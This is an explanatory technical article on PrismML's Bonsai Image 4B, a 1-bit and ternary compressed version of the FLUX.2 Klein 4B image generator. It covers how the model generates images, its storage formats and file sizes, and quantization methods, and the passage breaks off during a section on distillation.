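# Bonsai Image 4B: PrismML's 1-bit and ternary image generator for phones and laptops

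## What PrismML released and how the model makes an image

Bonsai Image 4B is a pair of AI image generators small enough to run on a phone. PrismML, a company that grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), released both on 26 May 2026. They turn text descriptions into images on the user's device, without a server. PrismML started with FLUX.2 Klein 4B, an open image generator from Black Forest Labs, and stored most of that model's numbers at much lower precision. This shrank the main network from 7.75 GB to roughly 1 GB.

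Those numbers are the model's weights. A neural network is mostly multiplication and addition: each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies every one of them by a weight, and adds up the products. Training means nudging the weights, over and over, until the outputs come out right. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the file that people download consists of little else. The "4B" in the name stands for about 4 billion of them. A weight normally takes up 16 bits, which allows tens of thousands of different values. In PrismML's *Introducing 1-bit and Ternary Bonsai Image 4B*, the launch post, the company describes two variants that allow far fewer:

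- In 1-bit Bonsai Image 4B, nearly every weight of the main network is −1 or +1, times a scale that it shares with its neighbours. This is the smallest version.
- In Ternary Bonsai Image 4B, a weight can also be 0. The file is a little larger and the pictures are better, and PrismML recommends this one as the default.

PrismML released the code and weights of both variants under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its press release (PrismML, 2026). The licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially. Black Forest Labs had released FLUX.2 Klein 4B under the same licence, so PrismML needed no special permission to publish a modified version.

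PrismML's documentation page, *Bonsai Image 4B*, lists four downloads, with one build of each variant for Apple chips and one for Nvidia graphics cards. The Apple builds use MLX, a programming framework for Apple's processors. The Nvidia builds use Gemlite, which supplies kernels (small programs written for one kind of chip) for low-bit arithmetic. A setup script in PrismML's public demo code detects the hardware and downloads the matching build, and a separate script starts a small studio that the user opens in the browser. CatchNip's *Bonsai Image Demo* keeps a pre-launch copy of the setup guide, which covers Nvidia cards under both Windows and Linux.

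People who would rather not touch a command line can use Bonsai Studio, an iPhone app that PrismML launched the same day. It runs the ternary variant, needs no internet connection and keeps prompts and pictures on the phone. PrismML advises an iPhone 15 Pro or newer with at least 8 GB of memory. (The company bills Bonsai Image as the first image model of its size to run directly on an iPhone.)

The model is designed to make images at 1024×1024 pixels, the native resolution given in its model card, PrismML's *bonsai-image-ternary-4B-mlx-2bit*. The software starts at 512×512, the default given in PrismML's documentation, because the smaller size makes a quick preview.

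### The company and its other models

Babak Hassibi, a professor at Caltech, co-founded and runs PrismML. Caltech owns the underlying patents and licenses them exclusively to the company, according to The Next Web's *Apple is in talks with the startup shrinking a 27B AI model*. Khosla Ventures and Cerberus Ventures back PrismML, which raised a $16.25 million seed round in March 2026. Google and Caltech have given it computing grants.

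Its first products were language models. On 31 March 2026 PrismML (2026) came out of stealth with 1-bit Bonsai 8B, which has 8 billion weights and occupies 1 GB, while a 16-bit model with as many weights needs 16 GB. The company released two smaller models at the same time, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights, and by May it had published ternary language models too. Bonsai Image applies the same 1-bit and ternary weight formats to image generation.

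PrismML has since returned to language models. On 14 July it released Bonsai 27B, which it made from Qwen3.6 27B, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists the original at roughly 54 GB and the 1-bit version at 3.9 GB, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro.

That model brought PrismML to wider notice because Apple was interested. On 9 July, MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) cited a report by The Information that Apple had met with PrismML about using its technology on iPhones. Hassibi then told CNBC that Apple and other companies were evaluating the technology. According to The Next Web, he called the talks very early, and Apple did not comment. A day later, Gizchina's *Mark Gurman Pours Cold Water on Apple acquiring PrismML* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's Apple reporter doubted any deal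 would follow. Hassibi, who heads the company that stood to gain, is the only participant who has spoken on the record, and no deal seems to have come of the talks so far.

PrismML released more language models in the autumn. It made the two largest from Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 27B. It presented the first on 17 September in *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, and an upgrade for coding and tool use on 24 November in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*. Both models accept images as input but don't generate them. In late November, PrismML's site menu also listed three smaller Bonsai 2 models (9B, 4B and 2B). Its "Bonsai Image" entry still linked to the May release, so that appears to be the company's current image model.

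### From prompt to picture

PrismML made Bonsai Image by compressing FLUX.2 Klein 4B, which Black Forest Labs released on 15 January 2026. Klein's makers include the creators of Stable Diffusion, an earlier and very widely used open image generator (Willison, 2026). "Klein" is German for "small", and the model is a compact member of the family that the company had introduced two months earlier in *FLUX.2* (2025). Klein consists of three networks that run one after another, and Bonsai Image has the same three.

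A prompt such as "a red fox in a snowy forest" goes first to the text encoder, a language model called Qwen3-4B. Such a model normally continues a text, but here the software only runs the prompt through it and copies out the numbers it computes along the way. These numbers come from three of its layers, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX.2 klein 4B bf16*, which describes a version of FLUX.2 klein 4B for Apple hardware. The result is a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and these lists represent the prompt's meaning in a form that the image network can use.

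The text encoder is about as large as the image network itself. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* (2026) counts roughly 4 billion weights for each, so the "4B" in the name leaves half of the system out. (The hosting service behind Replicate's *flux 2 klein 4b* names a different text encoder, based on Mistral 3. That is probably a mistake, since both NVIDIA and PrismML list Qwen3.)

FLUX.2 starts with random noise in a compressed image space defined by a separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE). One half of the VAE turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the other half turns such a grid back into a picture. Each position in this VAE's grid holds 32 numbers, compared with three colour values for a pixel. For a 1024×1024-pixel picture, the image network works on a grid of 64×64 patches, each representing a square of 16×16 pixels. It therefore processes 4,096 patches instead of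 more than a million pixels.

The software fills this grid with random numbers determined by a "seed", which the user can set. Using the same seed, prompt and software again gives the same picture, while changing the seed gives a different fox.

The next part, the diffusion transformer, does the drawing. It takes in the noisy grid and the text encoder's numbers and computes how to change the grid so that it looks a little more like a picture of the prompt. It does this four times, and each pass is called a denoising step.

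PrismML lists 25 blocks inside the transformer, and the data passes through them in order. Each block uses attention to mix information between entries, which are the image patches and pieces of text. It computes three lists of numbers for each entry, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the entry's query with the keys of all the others and mixes in their values, taking more from those that match better. This is how a patch that is turning into an ear depends on the word "fox" and on the patches where the rest of the head is forming. The block also passes each entry separately through further layers of weights.

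Five of the 25 blocks are double-stream blocks, in which text and image have separate weights and interact only through attention. The other twenty are single-stream blocks, which join text and image into one sequence and process both with the same weights. The usual reason for separating them at first is that the numbers representing text and images start out very different. Sharing the weights afterwards saves space.

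PrismML compressed the large matrices that hold nearly all the weights in these blocks. The choice makes sense because the device runs all 25 blocks in each of the four steps, which makes 100 block computations per picture, but runs the text encoder only once.

After the fourth step the grid holds a finished picture in compressed form. The second half of the VAE turns it into pixels.

### What the transformer predicts

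Black Forest Labs describes the model as a rectified flow transformer. "Rectified" means straightened, and the idea is to connect noise and picture by a straight line. Call the compressed picture x(0) and the random noise x(1). Everything in between is a blend, with t as the share of noise:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x(0) + t · x(1)

As t grows from 0 to 1, the blend moves from picture to noise at a constant velocity, which is just the difference of the two ends:

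v = x(1) − x(0)

In training, the software takes a real picture, draws some noise and a random t, and uses t to mix the picture with the noise. The network receives only this blend, t and the picture's description. It predicts v, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error.

Generation runs the other way. The device starts at t = 1 with pure noise, asks the network for the velocity, and moves a short way against it, to a smaller noise share s:

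x(s) = x(t) + (s − t) · v(x(t), t, prompt)

Since s is smaller than t, (s − t) is negative, and the step moves away from the noise. Suppose one number in the grid is −0.4 in the noise and should be 0.8 in the picture. The velocity is then −1.2. A step from t = 1 to s = 0.9 gives −0.4 + (−0.1) · (−1.2) = −0.28, which is a tenth of the way from −0.4 to 0.8.

With the true velocity, a single step from 1 to 0 would land exactly on the picture. The network can't predict that velocity from pure noise, because many pictures of foxes in the snow fit the prompt and the noise contains no hint of which one it should become. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average over all of them, so one full step would produce a blurred mixture of foxes. After a small step, the grid is slightly closer to some of these pictures than to others, and the next prediction can be more definite. Generation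 needs several steps because these changing predictions bend its path, even though the lines in training are straight.

Bonsai Image's four steps remove different amounts of noise. PrismML specifies a "shift" of 3.0, which usually means replacing each noise level t with 3t / (1 + 2t). If the sampler starts from evenly spaced values, as is common, the noise share falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and finally 0. The early steps, which determine the image's layout, are small. The last step accounts for half the total reduction in noise, and no later step can correct its errors.

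PrismML nevertheless calls the network a diffusion transformer. A commenter in Hacker News' *1-Bit Bonsai Image 4B Image Generation for Local Devices* objected that FLUX.2 is a rectified flow model. Strictly speaking, the commenter has a point, since classic diffusion models blend picture and noise in other proportions, and many of them predict the noise instead of a velocity. But the two kinds of model have much in common. Given the blend x(t), t and the velocity v, one can compute the noise as x(t) + (1 − t) · v and the picture as x(t) − t · v, so predicting one of the three also predicts the others. Both kinds start from noise and remove it in steps, often with the same kind of transformer, so "diffusion" has stuck as the general word. NVIDIA uses both terms for FLUX.2 Klein 4B on a single page.

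### How fifty steps became four

The small number of steps comes from distillation. Black Forest Labs publishes FLUX.2 Klein 4B in undistilled and distilled forms, and PrismML's figures for the original match the distilled one. The sample code in Black Forest Labs' card for the undistilled form, *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B*, sets 50 steps, while the sample code in the distilled form's card, which Kuau reproduces in *FLUX.2-klein-4B*, sets 4.

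In step distillation, a finished model serves as the teacher for a second model, usually a copy of itself. The teacher covers a stretch of the path in many small steps, and the student trains to cover the same stretch in one. The student learns to aim for where the bending path ends, whereas a single step by the teacher would only follow the path's initial direction. There are several methods for this, and Black Forest Labs hasn't published which one it used. Its announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, specifies the cut to four steps only for the larger 9B model. For the 4B model, the sample code and NVIDIA's description of it as "distilled" are clear enough evidence of the same cut.

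The two cards differ in a second setting, the guidance, which is 4.0 in the undistilled model and 1.0 in the distilled one. Guidance is a trick to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the velocity twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor g:

v = v(without prompt) + g · (v(with prompt) − v(without prompt))

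With g = 4 the prompt has much more influence, but each step needs a second prediction. With g = 1 the terms without the prompt cancel, so one prediction is enough. Black Forest Labs describes the undistilled model as trained "without step or guidance distillation", which implies that the distilled model had both and so also learned to predict the exaggerated velocity directly. The undistilled model takes fifty steps with two predictions each, or 100 runs of the transformer per picture, while the distilled model needs only 4 runs.

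That is a 25-fold saving, but PrismML had no part in it, because the uncompressed FLUX.2 Klein 4B also takes four steps. Descriptions of Bonsai Image tend to mention the four steps and the small weights together, which makes this easy to miss. omkamal's *Bonsai-Image-4B*, for example, introduces the model as compressed to ternary weights "and distilled to 4 steps".

Black Forest Labs says the undistilled model produces more varied pictures than the distilled one, and recommends it for further training. More steps would bring an ordinary flow model closer to the true path, but PrismML warns that using more than four in Bonsai Image hardly improves the picture and can introduce artifacts, as one would expect of a model trained to take large steps. Bonsai Image also can't use negative prompts, which list what the user doesn't want to see. In other generators, the prediction from a negative prompt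 replaces the one made without a prompt, but at a guidance of 1 this prediction has no effect.

### The missing editing function

Unlike the original FLUX.2 Klein 4B, Bonsai Image does not accept pictures as input. With the original, a user can upload a photograph and ask for a change, or supply several reference pictures for the model to combine. Black Forest Labs promotes having generation and editing in one model as a main feature, and NVIDIA lists inpainting (repainting a chosen part of a picture), style transfer and manipulating single objects among the model's uses.

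Bonsai Image makes pictures from text only. PrismML describes its task as text-to-image generation, and the commands in the documentation take a prompt, a size and a seed, but no picture. The company doesn't explain why the model lacks image input. PrismML kept the architecture of FLUX.2 Klein 4B intact, so the compressed transformer could perhaps still edit pictures if someone wrote the supporting software, including the half of the VAE that turns an uploaded photograph into a grid. It is unclear how well it would edit, because all three benchmarks in PrismML's launch post score pictures that the model made from text alone.

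## How binary and ternary weights are stored

In both variants of Bonsai Image, the weights share their scales in groups of 128. In the 1-bit variant the formula for a weight is

w = s · b, where b is −1 or +1

and in the ternary variant it is

w = s · t, where t is −1, 0 or +1

The scale s is a 16-bit floating-point number (FP16). If a group's scale is 0.02, each of its 128 weights is −0.02 or +0.02 in the 1-bit variant, and −0.02, 0 or +0.02 in the ternary variant. PrismML has to choose these scales and values so that the network still works.

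The zero is useful because it lets a unit in the network ignore an irrelevant input. Each unit adds up thousands of products of inputs and weights. With binary weights, all the inputs in a group count equally strongly, so the unit has to add or subtract even the irrelevant ones.

Although each group has only one magnitude, a matrix can have tens of thousands because it contains many groups. For example, one of the transformer's smaller compressed matrices has 3,072 rows of 3,072 weights. Each row has 24 groups, so the matrix has 73,728 scales.

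### Effective bits per weight

A binary weight needs one bit. In PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit*, the model card of an earlier language model in the same format, 0 stands for −s and 1 for +s. A group therefore takes 128 bits for the signs and 16 for the scale, or 18 bytes in total. Per weight, this comes to

1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits

The same 128 weights in FP16 fill 256 bytes, which is 14.2 times as much.

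A ternary weight needs more than one bit, which can only distinguish two values, but less than two bits, which can distinguish four. The exact figure comes from counting combinations. A series of k ternary values has 3^k possible combinations, and it takes log2(3^k) bits to tell them apart, which is log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits for each value. With the scale, that makes

log2(3) + 16/128 ≈ 1.71 bits

or 9.4 times less than FP16.

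The group size is a compromise, because scales can fit their weights more closely in smaller groups, but each weight then takes more storage. A binary weight would take 1.5 bits with 32 weights per scale and 1.06 bits with 256.

Ordinary file compression doesn't shrink the weights further, at least when they're binary. *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit vision4bit*, a repackaged version of PrismML's 1-bit 27B language model, includes a test in which two standard compression programs failed to shrink 67 MB of its sign bits. Plus and minus were equally common, with no pattern the programs could exploit. Bonsai Image is a different network, but its signs are probably about as random.

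The saving also depends on keeping the weights packed. For software that can't read low-bit formats, PrismML publishes *bonsai-image-binary-4B-unpacked*, a version of the 1-bit model that stores every weight as a 16-bit number. This version is as large as the original model, although each group of weights in its compressed layers still has only two different values.

### Why the whole transformer shrinks less

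According to PrismML, the transformer shrinks from 7.75 GB to 0.93 GB with binary weights and 1.21 GB with ternary weights. These are reductions of 8.3 and 6.4 times, rather than 14.2 and 9.4 times, because a small part of the network stays in FP16. The larger reductions would take the transformer to 0.54 GB and 0.83 GB.

PrismML compressed 100 large matrices in the 25 blocks. Each of the five double-stream blocks has 12 of them, six for the image and six for the text. Each set of six has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two for the MLP, which processes each entry separately. The twenty single-stream blocks each merge the attention and MLP matrices into two bigger ones, so the total is 5 · 12 + 20 · 2 = 100.

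The largest layers left in FP16 are the modulation layers. They turn the noise level into numbers that rescale and shift the data inside the blocks, so that the transformer can treat pure noise differently from a nearly finished picture. PrismML also kept FP16 weights in the embedders, which convert the incoming patches, text and noise level to the transformer's internal format, and in the output layers, which produce the predicted velocity.

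PrismML says it kept these layers in FP16 for image quality and stability. That is plausible, especially for modulation. FLUX.2 computes the modulation numbers once per denoising step and reuses them in all blocks of the same kind, so an error there would recur up to twenty times. (The launch post calls the exceptions "the projection layers", which is confusing, because the query, key and value projections are among the compressed matrices.)

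The published sizes reveal how large the exceptions are. If f is the share of weights that stay in FP16, then

7.75 · (f + (1 − f) · 1.125/16) = 0.93

for the 1-bit variant, which gives f ≈ 5.3%. The same equation with 1.71 bits and 1.21 GB gives 5.5%. So roughly 5.4% of the weights stay in FP16, and they take up about 0.42 GB. That is 45% of the 1-bit file, or well over two fifths, and 35% of the ternary one.

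We can check this by counting the weights. According to codeShare's *Flux2Klein_AIO / transformer /config.json*, a copy of the base model's configuration file, the transformer is 24 · 128 = 3,072 numbers wide, and its MLPs are three times as wide. With these dimensions, the 100 matrices contain 3.68 billion weights, and the rest of the transformer contains about 0.195 billion. At 16 bits each, all these weights take up 7.75 GB, which is exactly PrismML's figure.

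By this count, the FP16 share is 5.0%, or 0.39 GB. This agrees better with the figures in PrismML's launch post (about 5%) and model card (less than 5%). But it predicts files of 0.91 GB and 1.18 GB, which are 0.02 to 0.03 GB smaller than the published sizes, and it is unclear what accounts for the difference. By either method, the FP16 layers take up more than two fifths of the 0.93 GB file.

These layers also limit what more compression could achieve. Even if the 100 matrices took up no space, about 0.4 GB would remain, so the reduction could not exceed around 19 times. For the same reason, going from ternary to binary makes the compressed layers 34% smaller but the whole transformer only 23% smaller.

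In *Bonsai-Image 4B (binary)*, biali converted the 1-bit model for another program and then cut the two largest layers still at 16 bits, both modulation layers, to 8 bits. By the count above, this saves about 0.1 GB. biali reports a negligible loss of quality and shows sample pictures from before and after. This is thin evidence, but 8 bits is a mild cut, and PrismML may have been more cautious with these layers than it needed to be.

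### Why the ternary file is larger than 1.21 GB

The ternary variant's size of 1.21 GB is calculated at 1.585 bits per ternary value, but the Apple build stores each value in 2 bits.

*Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf*, PrismML's card for a ternary language model, describes such a format. The slot holds a code q from 0 to 3, and the software computes the weight as (q − 1) · s, so the codes 0, 1 and 2 stand for −s, 0 and +s. The fourth code would mean +2s, but PrismML reserves it for future extensions and no weight uses it. Each group takes 32 bytes for the codes and 2 for the scale, or 2.125 bits per weight.

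On Apple devices there is a second overhead. MLX has a general format for low-bit weights with two FP16 numbers per group, a scale and a bias:

w = scale · q + bias

For ternary weights, a scale of s and a bias of −s give the right three values. For binary weights, the schas to be 2s and the bias −s. The bias is redundant because it can always be calculated from the scale, but it takes up another 16 bits per group. This increases the storage per ternary weight to 2 + 32/128 = 2.25 bits. The redundant biases take up 0.42 GB in the repackaged 27B language model and 0.06 GB in Bonsai Image, which has far fewer groups (about 29 million).

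These two overheads explain the actual file size. The 3.68 billion ternary weights take 1.04 GB at 2.25 bits each, and the FP16 layers add 0.39 GB. The total is 1.43 GB, the size PrismML lists in its model card for the Apple build. This is a 5.4-fold reduction from the original 7.75 GB, instead of 6.4-fold.

PrismML gives both sizes in its model card and attributes the difference to packing and alignment. In its documentation, however, it lists 1.21 GB for both the Apple and Nvidia builds, even though the 3.88 GB it gives for the complete Apple payload is correct only if it includes the 1.43 GB transformer. The Nvidia build's name also indicates a 2-bit format, so its transformer is probably larger than 1.21 GB too.

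The 1-bit variant has no unused codes, but on Apple devices it also stores the redundant bias, which raises its storage to 1.25 bits per weight. Subtracting the text encoder and the VAE from PrismML's 3.42 GB payload leaves 0.97 GB for the transformer, which matches the size calculated from the weight count.

| Format of the compressed layers | Bits per weight | Whole transformer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
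| FP16 (original) | 16 | 7.75 GB | – |
| Binary, calculated | 1.125 | 0.93 GB | 8.3× |
| Binary, Apple build | 1.25 | 0.97 GB | 8.0× |
| Ternary, calculated | 1.71 | 1.21 GB | 6.4× |
| Ternary, Apple build | 2.25 | 1.43 GB | 5.4× |

On a Mac or an iPhone, the ternary variant is therefore 0.46 GB larger than the binary one, rather than 0.28 GB larger as the headline sizes imply.

### Five ternary values in one byte

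Ternary weights can be packed more tightly than four to a byte. A byte can take 256 different values, but four ternary weights have only 3^4 = 81 combinations, so storing them in 2-bit slots leaves most of the byte's values unused. Five ternary weights have 3^5 = 243 combinations, so they also fit in one byte.

To pack them, one adds 1 to each value, so that −1, 0 and +1 become 0, 1 and 2, and reads the results as the digits of a number in base 3. The values +1, 0, −1, −1, +1 become the digits 2, 1, 0, 0, 2, and the byte is

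2 · 81 + 1 · 27 + 0 · 9 + 0 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 191

Dividing by 3 again and again, and noting the remainders, recovers the digits from last to first.

Packing five ternary values into each byte takes 1.6 bits per value, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.585. A group of 128 doesn't divide evenly by five, so Bonsai Image would need 26 bytes for each group's values and 2 for its scale, or 1.75 bits per weight. Based on its weight count, the transformer would then take about 1.20 GB. PrismML could reach its headline size in practice, but it would need a different file format and software to read it.

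Base-3 packing takes more work to unpack. To read a 2-bit slot, a processor only has to shift the byte and keep two bits, which takes very little computation, while base-3 digits require arithmetic for each value. In *ggml-quants : ternary packing for TriLMs and BitNet b1.58*, the programmer compilade added both kinds of packing to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, and compared them. The 2-bit version was faster on every processor tested, even though compilade had replaced the divisions in base-3 unpacking with faster multiplications. Its lead ranged from 15% on the chip of a 2017 Android phone to a factor of two on an Intel laptop chip. However, base-3 packing made a language model with 3.9 billion weights 15% smaller (948 MiB instead of 1,113 MiB).

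Those tests measured the core calculation on CPUs, and Bonsai Image runs on GPUs, where the ratio could be different. The more immediate obstacle on GPUs is that somebody has to write a kernel for every format and every kind of chip. For example, the smaller file of *Bonsai 8B llama*, a repackaged version of PrismML's ternary 8B language model, takes 2.06 bits per weight but only runs on the CPU, because llama.cpp had no GPU kernel for that format. For GPUs, the packager put the same ternary weights into a more general format that takes 2.9 bits per weight.

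PrismML made a similar choice on Apple hardware. Standard MLX already supports 2-bit weights, so the ternary variant can use existing kernels. It does not support 1-bit weights, so PrismML maintains its own version of MLX for those.

### Language models without the FP16 layers

PrismML's later language models come much closer to the full 9.4-fold and 14.2-fold reductions. In Ternary Bonsai 27B, from July 2026, all the large layers of the language network are ternary, including those that read in and put out words. PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf* advertises the model as having "no high-precision escape hatches", and only a negligible number of normalization and scale parameters are more precise. (The separate network for reading images uses 4 bits.)

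The comparison is a little unfair to Bonsai Image, because nearly three quarters of its FP16 weights are in the modulation layers. A language model of this kind has no such layers, since it doesn't have to handle different noise levels.

The 27B model has the same gap between calculated and actual size. At 1.71 bits per weight, it would take 5.9 GB, down from about 54 GB, and PrismML used the 5.9 GB figure in its launch post. The actual file takes about 7.2 GB, a 7.5-fold reduction, because it also uses 2-bit slots. PrismML says it is working on kernels that would close the gap.

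For its successor, Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, PrismML again gives a size of 5.9 GB but raises the effective bits per weight to 1.76 without explaining the increase. Packing five values per byte in groups of 128 would take 1.75 bits per weight, so the new figure might describe a tighter file format, but this is a guess.

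## How a trained network is cut to one or two bits per weight

The simplest way to get binary weights is to round the ones a network already has. Take a group of n weights and look for the scale s and the signs b that change them least, measured by the sum of squared differences:

E = Σ (w − s · b)²

Whatever the scale, the best b for each weight is its own sign, because the rounded weight then lands on the right side of zero. Only a difference in size remains, so E = Σ (|w| − s)². The number with the smallest total squared distance to a list of numbers is their average. The best binary scale is therefore the mean absolute value of the group, and the remaining error is

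E = Σ w² − n · s²

For example, if a group held only the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and −0.4, their absolute values would average 0.35, so the weights would become 0.35, −0.35, 0.35 and −0.35. The squares of the original weights add up to 0.62, and the squared error is 0.62 − 4 · 0.35² = 0.13, or 21% of that sum. Nearly all of the error comes from −0.1 and 0.6, which each change by 0.25.

With ternary weights, one also has to decide which weights to set to 0. Suppose we keep the k largest and drop the rest. By the same argument, the best scale is the mean absolute value of the weights we keep, and the error is Σ w² − k · s². So we can try every k and take the one with the largest k · s²:

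- k = 1 keeps only 0.6, and k · s² is 0.36.
- k = 2 adds −0.4, which gives 0.50.
- k = 3 adds 0.3, which gives 0.563.
- k = 4 keeps everything, which gives 0.49, as in the binary case.

The best choice is to drop −0.1 and average the other three. The group becomes 0.433, 0, 0.433 and −0.433, and the error falls to 9%. (In the best solution, the dropped weights are always those smaller than half the scale, since they are closer to 0 than to s.)

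Real groups have larger errors than this one because 128 weights share a scale. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is σ, the best binary scale is √(2/π) · σ ≈ 0.80σ, and the error is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. The best ternary rule sets every weight with magnitude below 0.61σ to zero, which is 46% of the weights, and uses a scale of 1.22σ for the rest, for an error of about 19%. A 4-bit format allows sixteen levels, which reduce the error to about 1% if they are well placed.

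### What rounding errors do to a picture

Errors in the weights carry over to the outputs. If a unit's inputs are about equally large and unrelated to each other, the average squared error of its sum with binary weights is also 36% of the average squared sum. The typical error is then 60% as large as the typical output, since √0.36 = 0.6.

The next layer works with these wrong numbers and adds errors of its own. To see how fast errors can build up, we can take a crude model of ten successive layers with random weights and compare its final outputs with and without rounding. Their correlation is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

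| Values per weight | Squared error | Typical error relative to a unit's output | Correlation after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (binary) | 36% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 3 (ternary) | 19% | 44% | 0.35 |
| 4 (full 2-bit) | 12% | 34% | 0.54 |
| 16 (4-bit) | 1% | 10% | 0.95 |

A diffusion transformer is more robust than this chain, because each block adds its result to the data instead of replacing it. But errors can still build up over the 25 blocks of FLUX.2 Klein 4B, and the table at least shows why 4 bits are fairly easy while one or two bits need a better method than rounding.

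In image generation, rounding the weights also causes errors at every denoising step. All four steps use the same rounded weights, so their errors tend to push the grid in the same direction. With Bonsai Image's step sizes, a velocity error of size e repeated at all four steps shifts the result by e, whereas four unrelated errors of that size would partly cancel and shift it by about 0.59e. After the first step, the grid is also slightly off its path, so the network receives inputs that it didn't see in training.

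Errors build up in a similar way when developers round the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. *JustQuant* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these errors enter at every denoising step, distort the data inside the network and make the pictures less varied.

Language models are partly protected from small errors because they pick each word from a list, and the same word often still has the highest score when the scores are slightly wrong. An image network outputs a grid of continuous numbers, and the VAE carries any errors in them into the pixels.

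### Calibration after training

Calibration chooses low-bit weights by their effect on what the network computes, whereas plain rounding only keeps each weight close to its old value. A developer runs sample prompts through the original network, records the inputs that reach each layer, and chooses the low-bit weights that best preserve that layer's outputs for those inputs. Researchers call this post-training quantization because the network as a whole is not retrained.

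The miniature group shows why this helps. Suppose the inputs to its second and third weights, −0.1 and 0.6, always have the same value x. Together the two weights contribute 0.5x to the sum. Binary rounding turns them into −0.35 and +0.35, so their contributions cancel. Flipping the −0.35 to +0.35 makes the pair contribute 0.7x, an error of 0.2x instead of 0.5x. The unit's output is more accurate even though the flipped weight is further from its original value.

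GPTQ, a widely used method, does something similar on large models. It rounds a layer's weights in steps, and after each step adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the errors so far. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025) cites results in which GPTQ cut a language model with 175 billion weights to 4 bits per weight, and a later method, QuIP, cut one with 70 billion to 2 and 3 bits.

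Diffusion transformers become hard to quantize at around 3 bits. *LRQ-DiT* (2025) reports that ViDiT-Q, then the leading calibration method, performed well with 4-bit weights but deteriorated at 3 bits. The FLUX models lost unusually little quality, producing good pictures at 4 bits even with a simple method. That is mildly encouraging for Bonsai Image, though the tests used the earlier FLUX.1 models.

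Calibration has a particular problem with image generators, because the activations change with the noise level and the prompt. A sample that represents one step well may represent another badly. Lee, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitQuant*, avoid the sample altogether. They multiply a layer's inputs by a rotation matrix Π and its weights by the reverse rotation, which leaves the result unchanged:

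W · x = (W · Πᵀ) · (Π · x)

The rotation mixes the numbers so thoroughly that, after rescaling, they follow nearly the same bell curve in every layer and step. The best rounding levels for a bell curve are known in advance, so one fixed set works everywhere. With 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, Lee and colleagues got usable pictures from FLUX.1, while the earlier methods they tested produced noise.

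Two bits per weight is therefore possible without retraining, at least for "usable" pictures. But the two-bit format has four values per weight, while Bonsai Image has two or three. However, the 4-bit activations made the task harder, and PrismML describes only the weights of Bonsai Image as binary or ternary.

### Training with rounded weights

Calibration adjusts one layer at a time, or a few together. Quantization-aware training adjusts the whole network while it runs with low-bit weights, so later layers can compensate for the errors of earlier ones.

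The obstacle is that training needs many tiny changes, and a binary weight can't change by a tiny amount. Developers therefore keep a precise copy of every weight during training. Each round goes as follows:

1. The software rounds the precise weights to binary or ternary values.
2. The network makes its prediction with the rounded weights, and the software measures the error.
3. It calculates the gradient, which specifies for each rounded weight how a small change would affect the error.
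4. It applies the correction to the precise copy and starts again.

The fourth step uses the straight-through estimator, which passes the rounded weight's gradient directly to the precise weight, as if rounding changed nothing. This is needed because a small change in the precise weight usually has no effect on its rounded value, so the correct gradient is zero and the network would not learn from it. Geoffrey Hinton taught the method in an online course in 2012, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville described it in a paper in 2013.

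Suppose a precise weight is −0.1, which rounds to −s, and each training round raises it by 0.03. The binary weight stays at −s for three rounds, then flips to +s in the fourth, when the precise weight reaches +0.02. The precise copy thus accumulates corrections that are too small to flip the binary weight individually. After training, the developer discards the precise copy and keeps only the signs and scales.

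The gradient is wrong, but using it usually works for weights. It is riskier for activations. When a network rounds its activations too, the gradient passes through one approximation after another on its way back through the layers. Yang and colleagues attribute the biased and noisy corrections that spoil training at 4-bit activations to this accumulation. If activations stay at full precision, the gradient passes back through the layers without crossing any rounding, and the only rounding each weight's gradient crosses is that weight's own.

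The best-known ternary language model is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, which Ma, Wang and colleagues introduced in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024). They trained it with ternary weights from the start. Its rounding rule uses the mean absolute value of all the weights in a matrix as the scale, and sets weights whose absolute value is below half the scale to 0. For weights that follow a bell curve, this leaves an error of 26%, compared with 19% for the best ternary rule, but the difference hardly matters because the weights can adapt during training. With 3 billion weights, BitNet b1.58 predicted text slightly better than a comparable 16-bit model (perplexity 9.91 against 10.04, where lower is better).

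So ternary weights do not greatly handicap a network trained with them from the start. But training from scratch is expensive, and it doesn't help a company that wants to compress someone else's finished model. A MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine distinguishes BitNet, which is trained from scratch, from PrismML's Bonsai 27B, which is a new representation of an existing model.

Developers can also start quantization-aware training from a finished network, which takes far less training because the signs and rough sizes of the weights are already useful. With either starting point, the resulting network may still lose quality. Apple used quantization-aware training to cut its on-device language model to 2 bits per weight, then trained small add-on networks for particular tasks to recover lost quality, according to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*.

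### Learning from the original network

A developer who compresses a finished model has the original to hand, and can use it as a teacher. This is distillation again, but with a different purpose from the step distillation that took FLUX.2 from fifty steps to four. Here the teacher and the student take the same steps and have the same architecture, and only the precision of their weights differs. The student sees a noisy grid, a noise level and a prompt, and training reduces the squared difference between the two predictions:

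L = ‖v(student) − v(teacher)‖²

The teacher's prediction is a better training signal than real pictures. In ordinary training, the target depends on which picture happened to be mixed with the noise. The teacher's prediction averages over all the pictures that could have produced the same noisy image, so the student gets a less noisy target.

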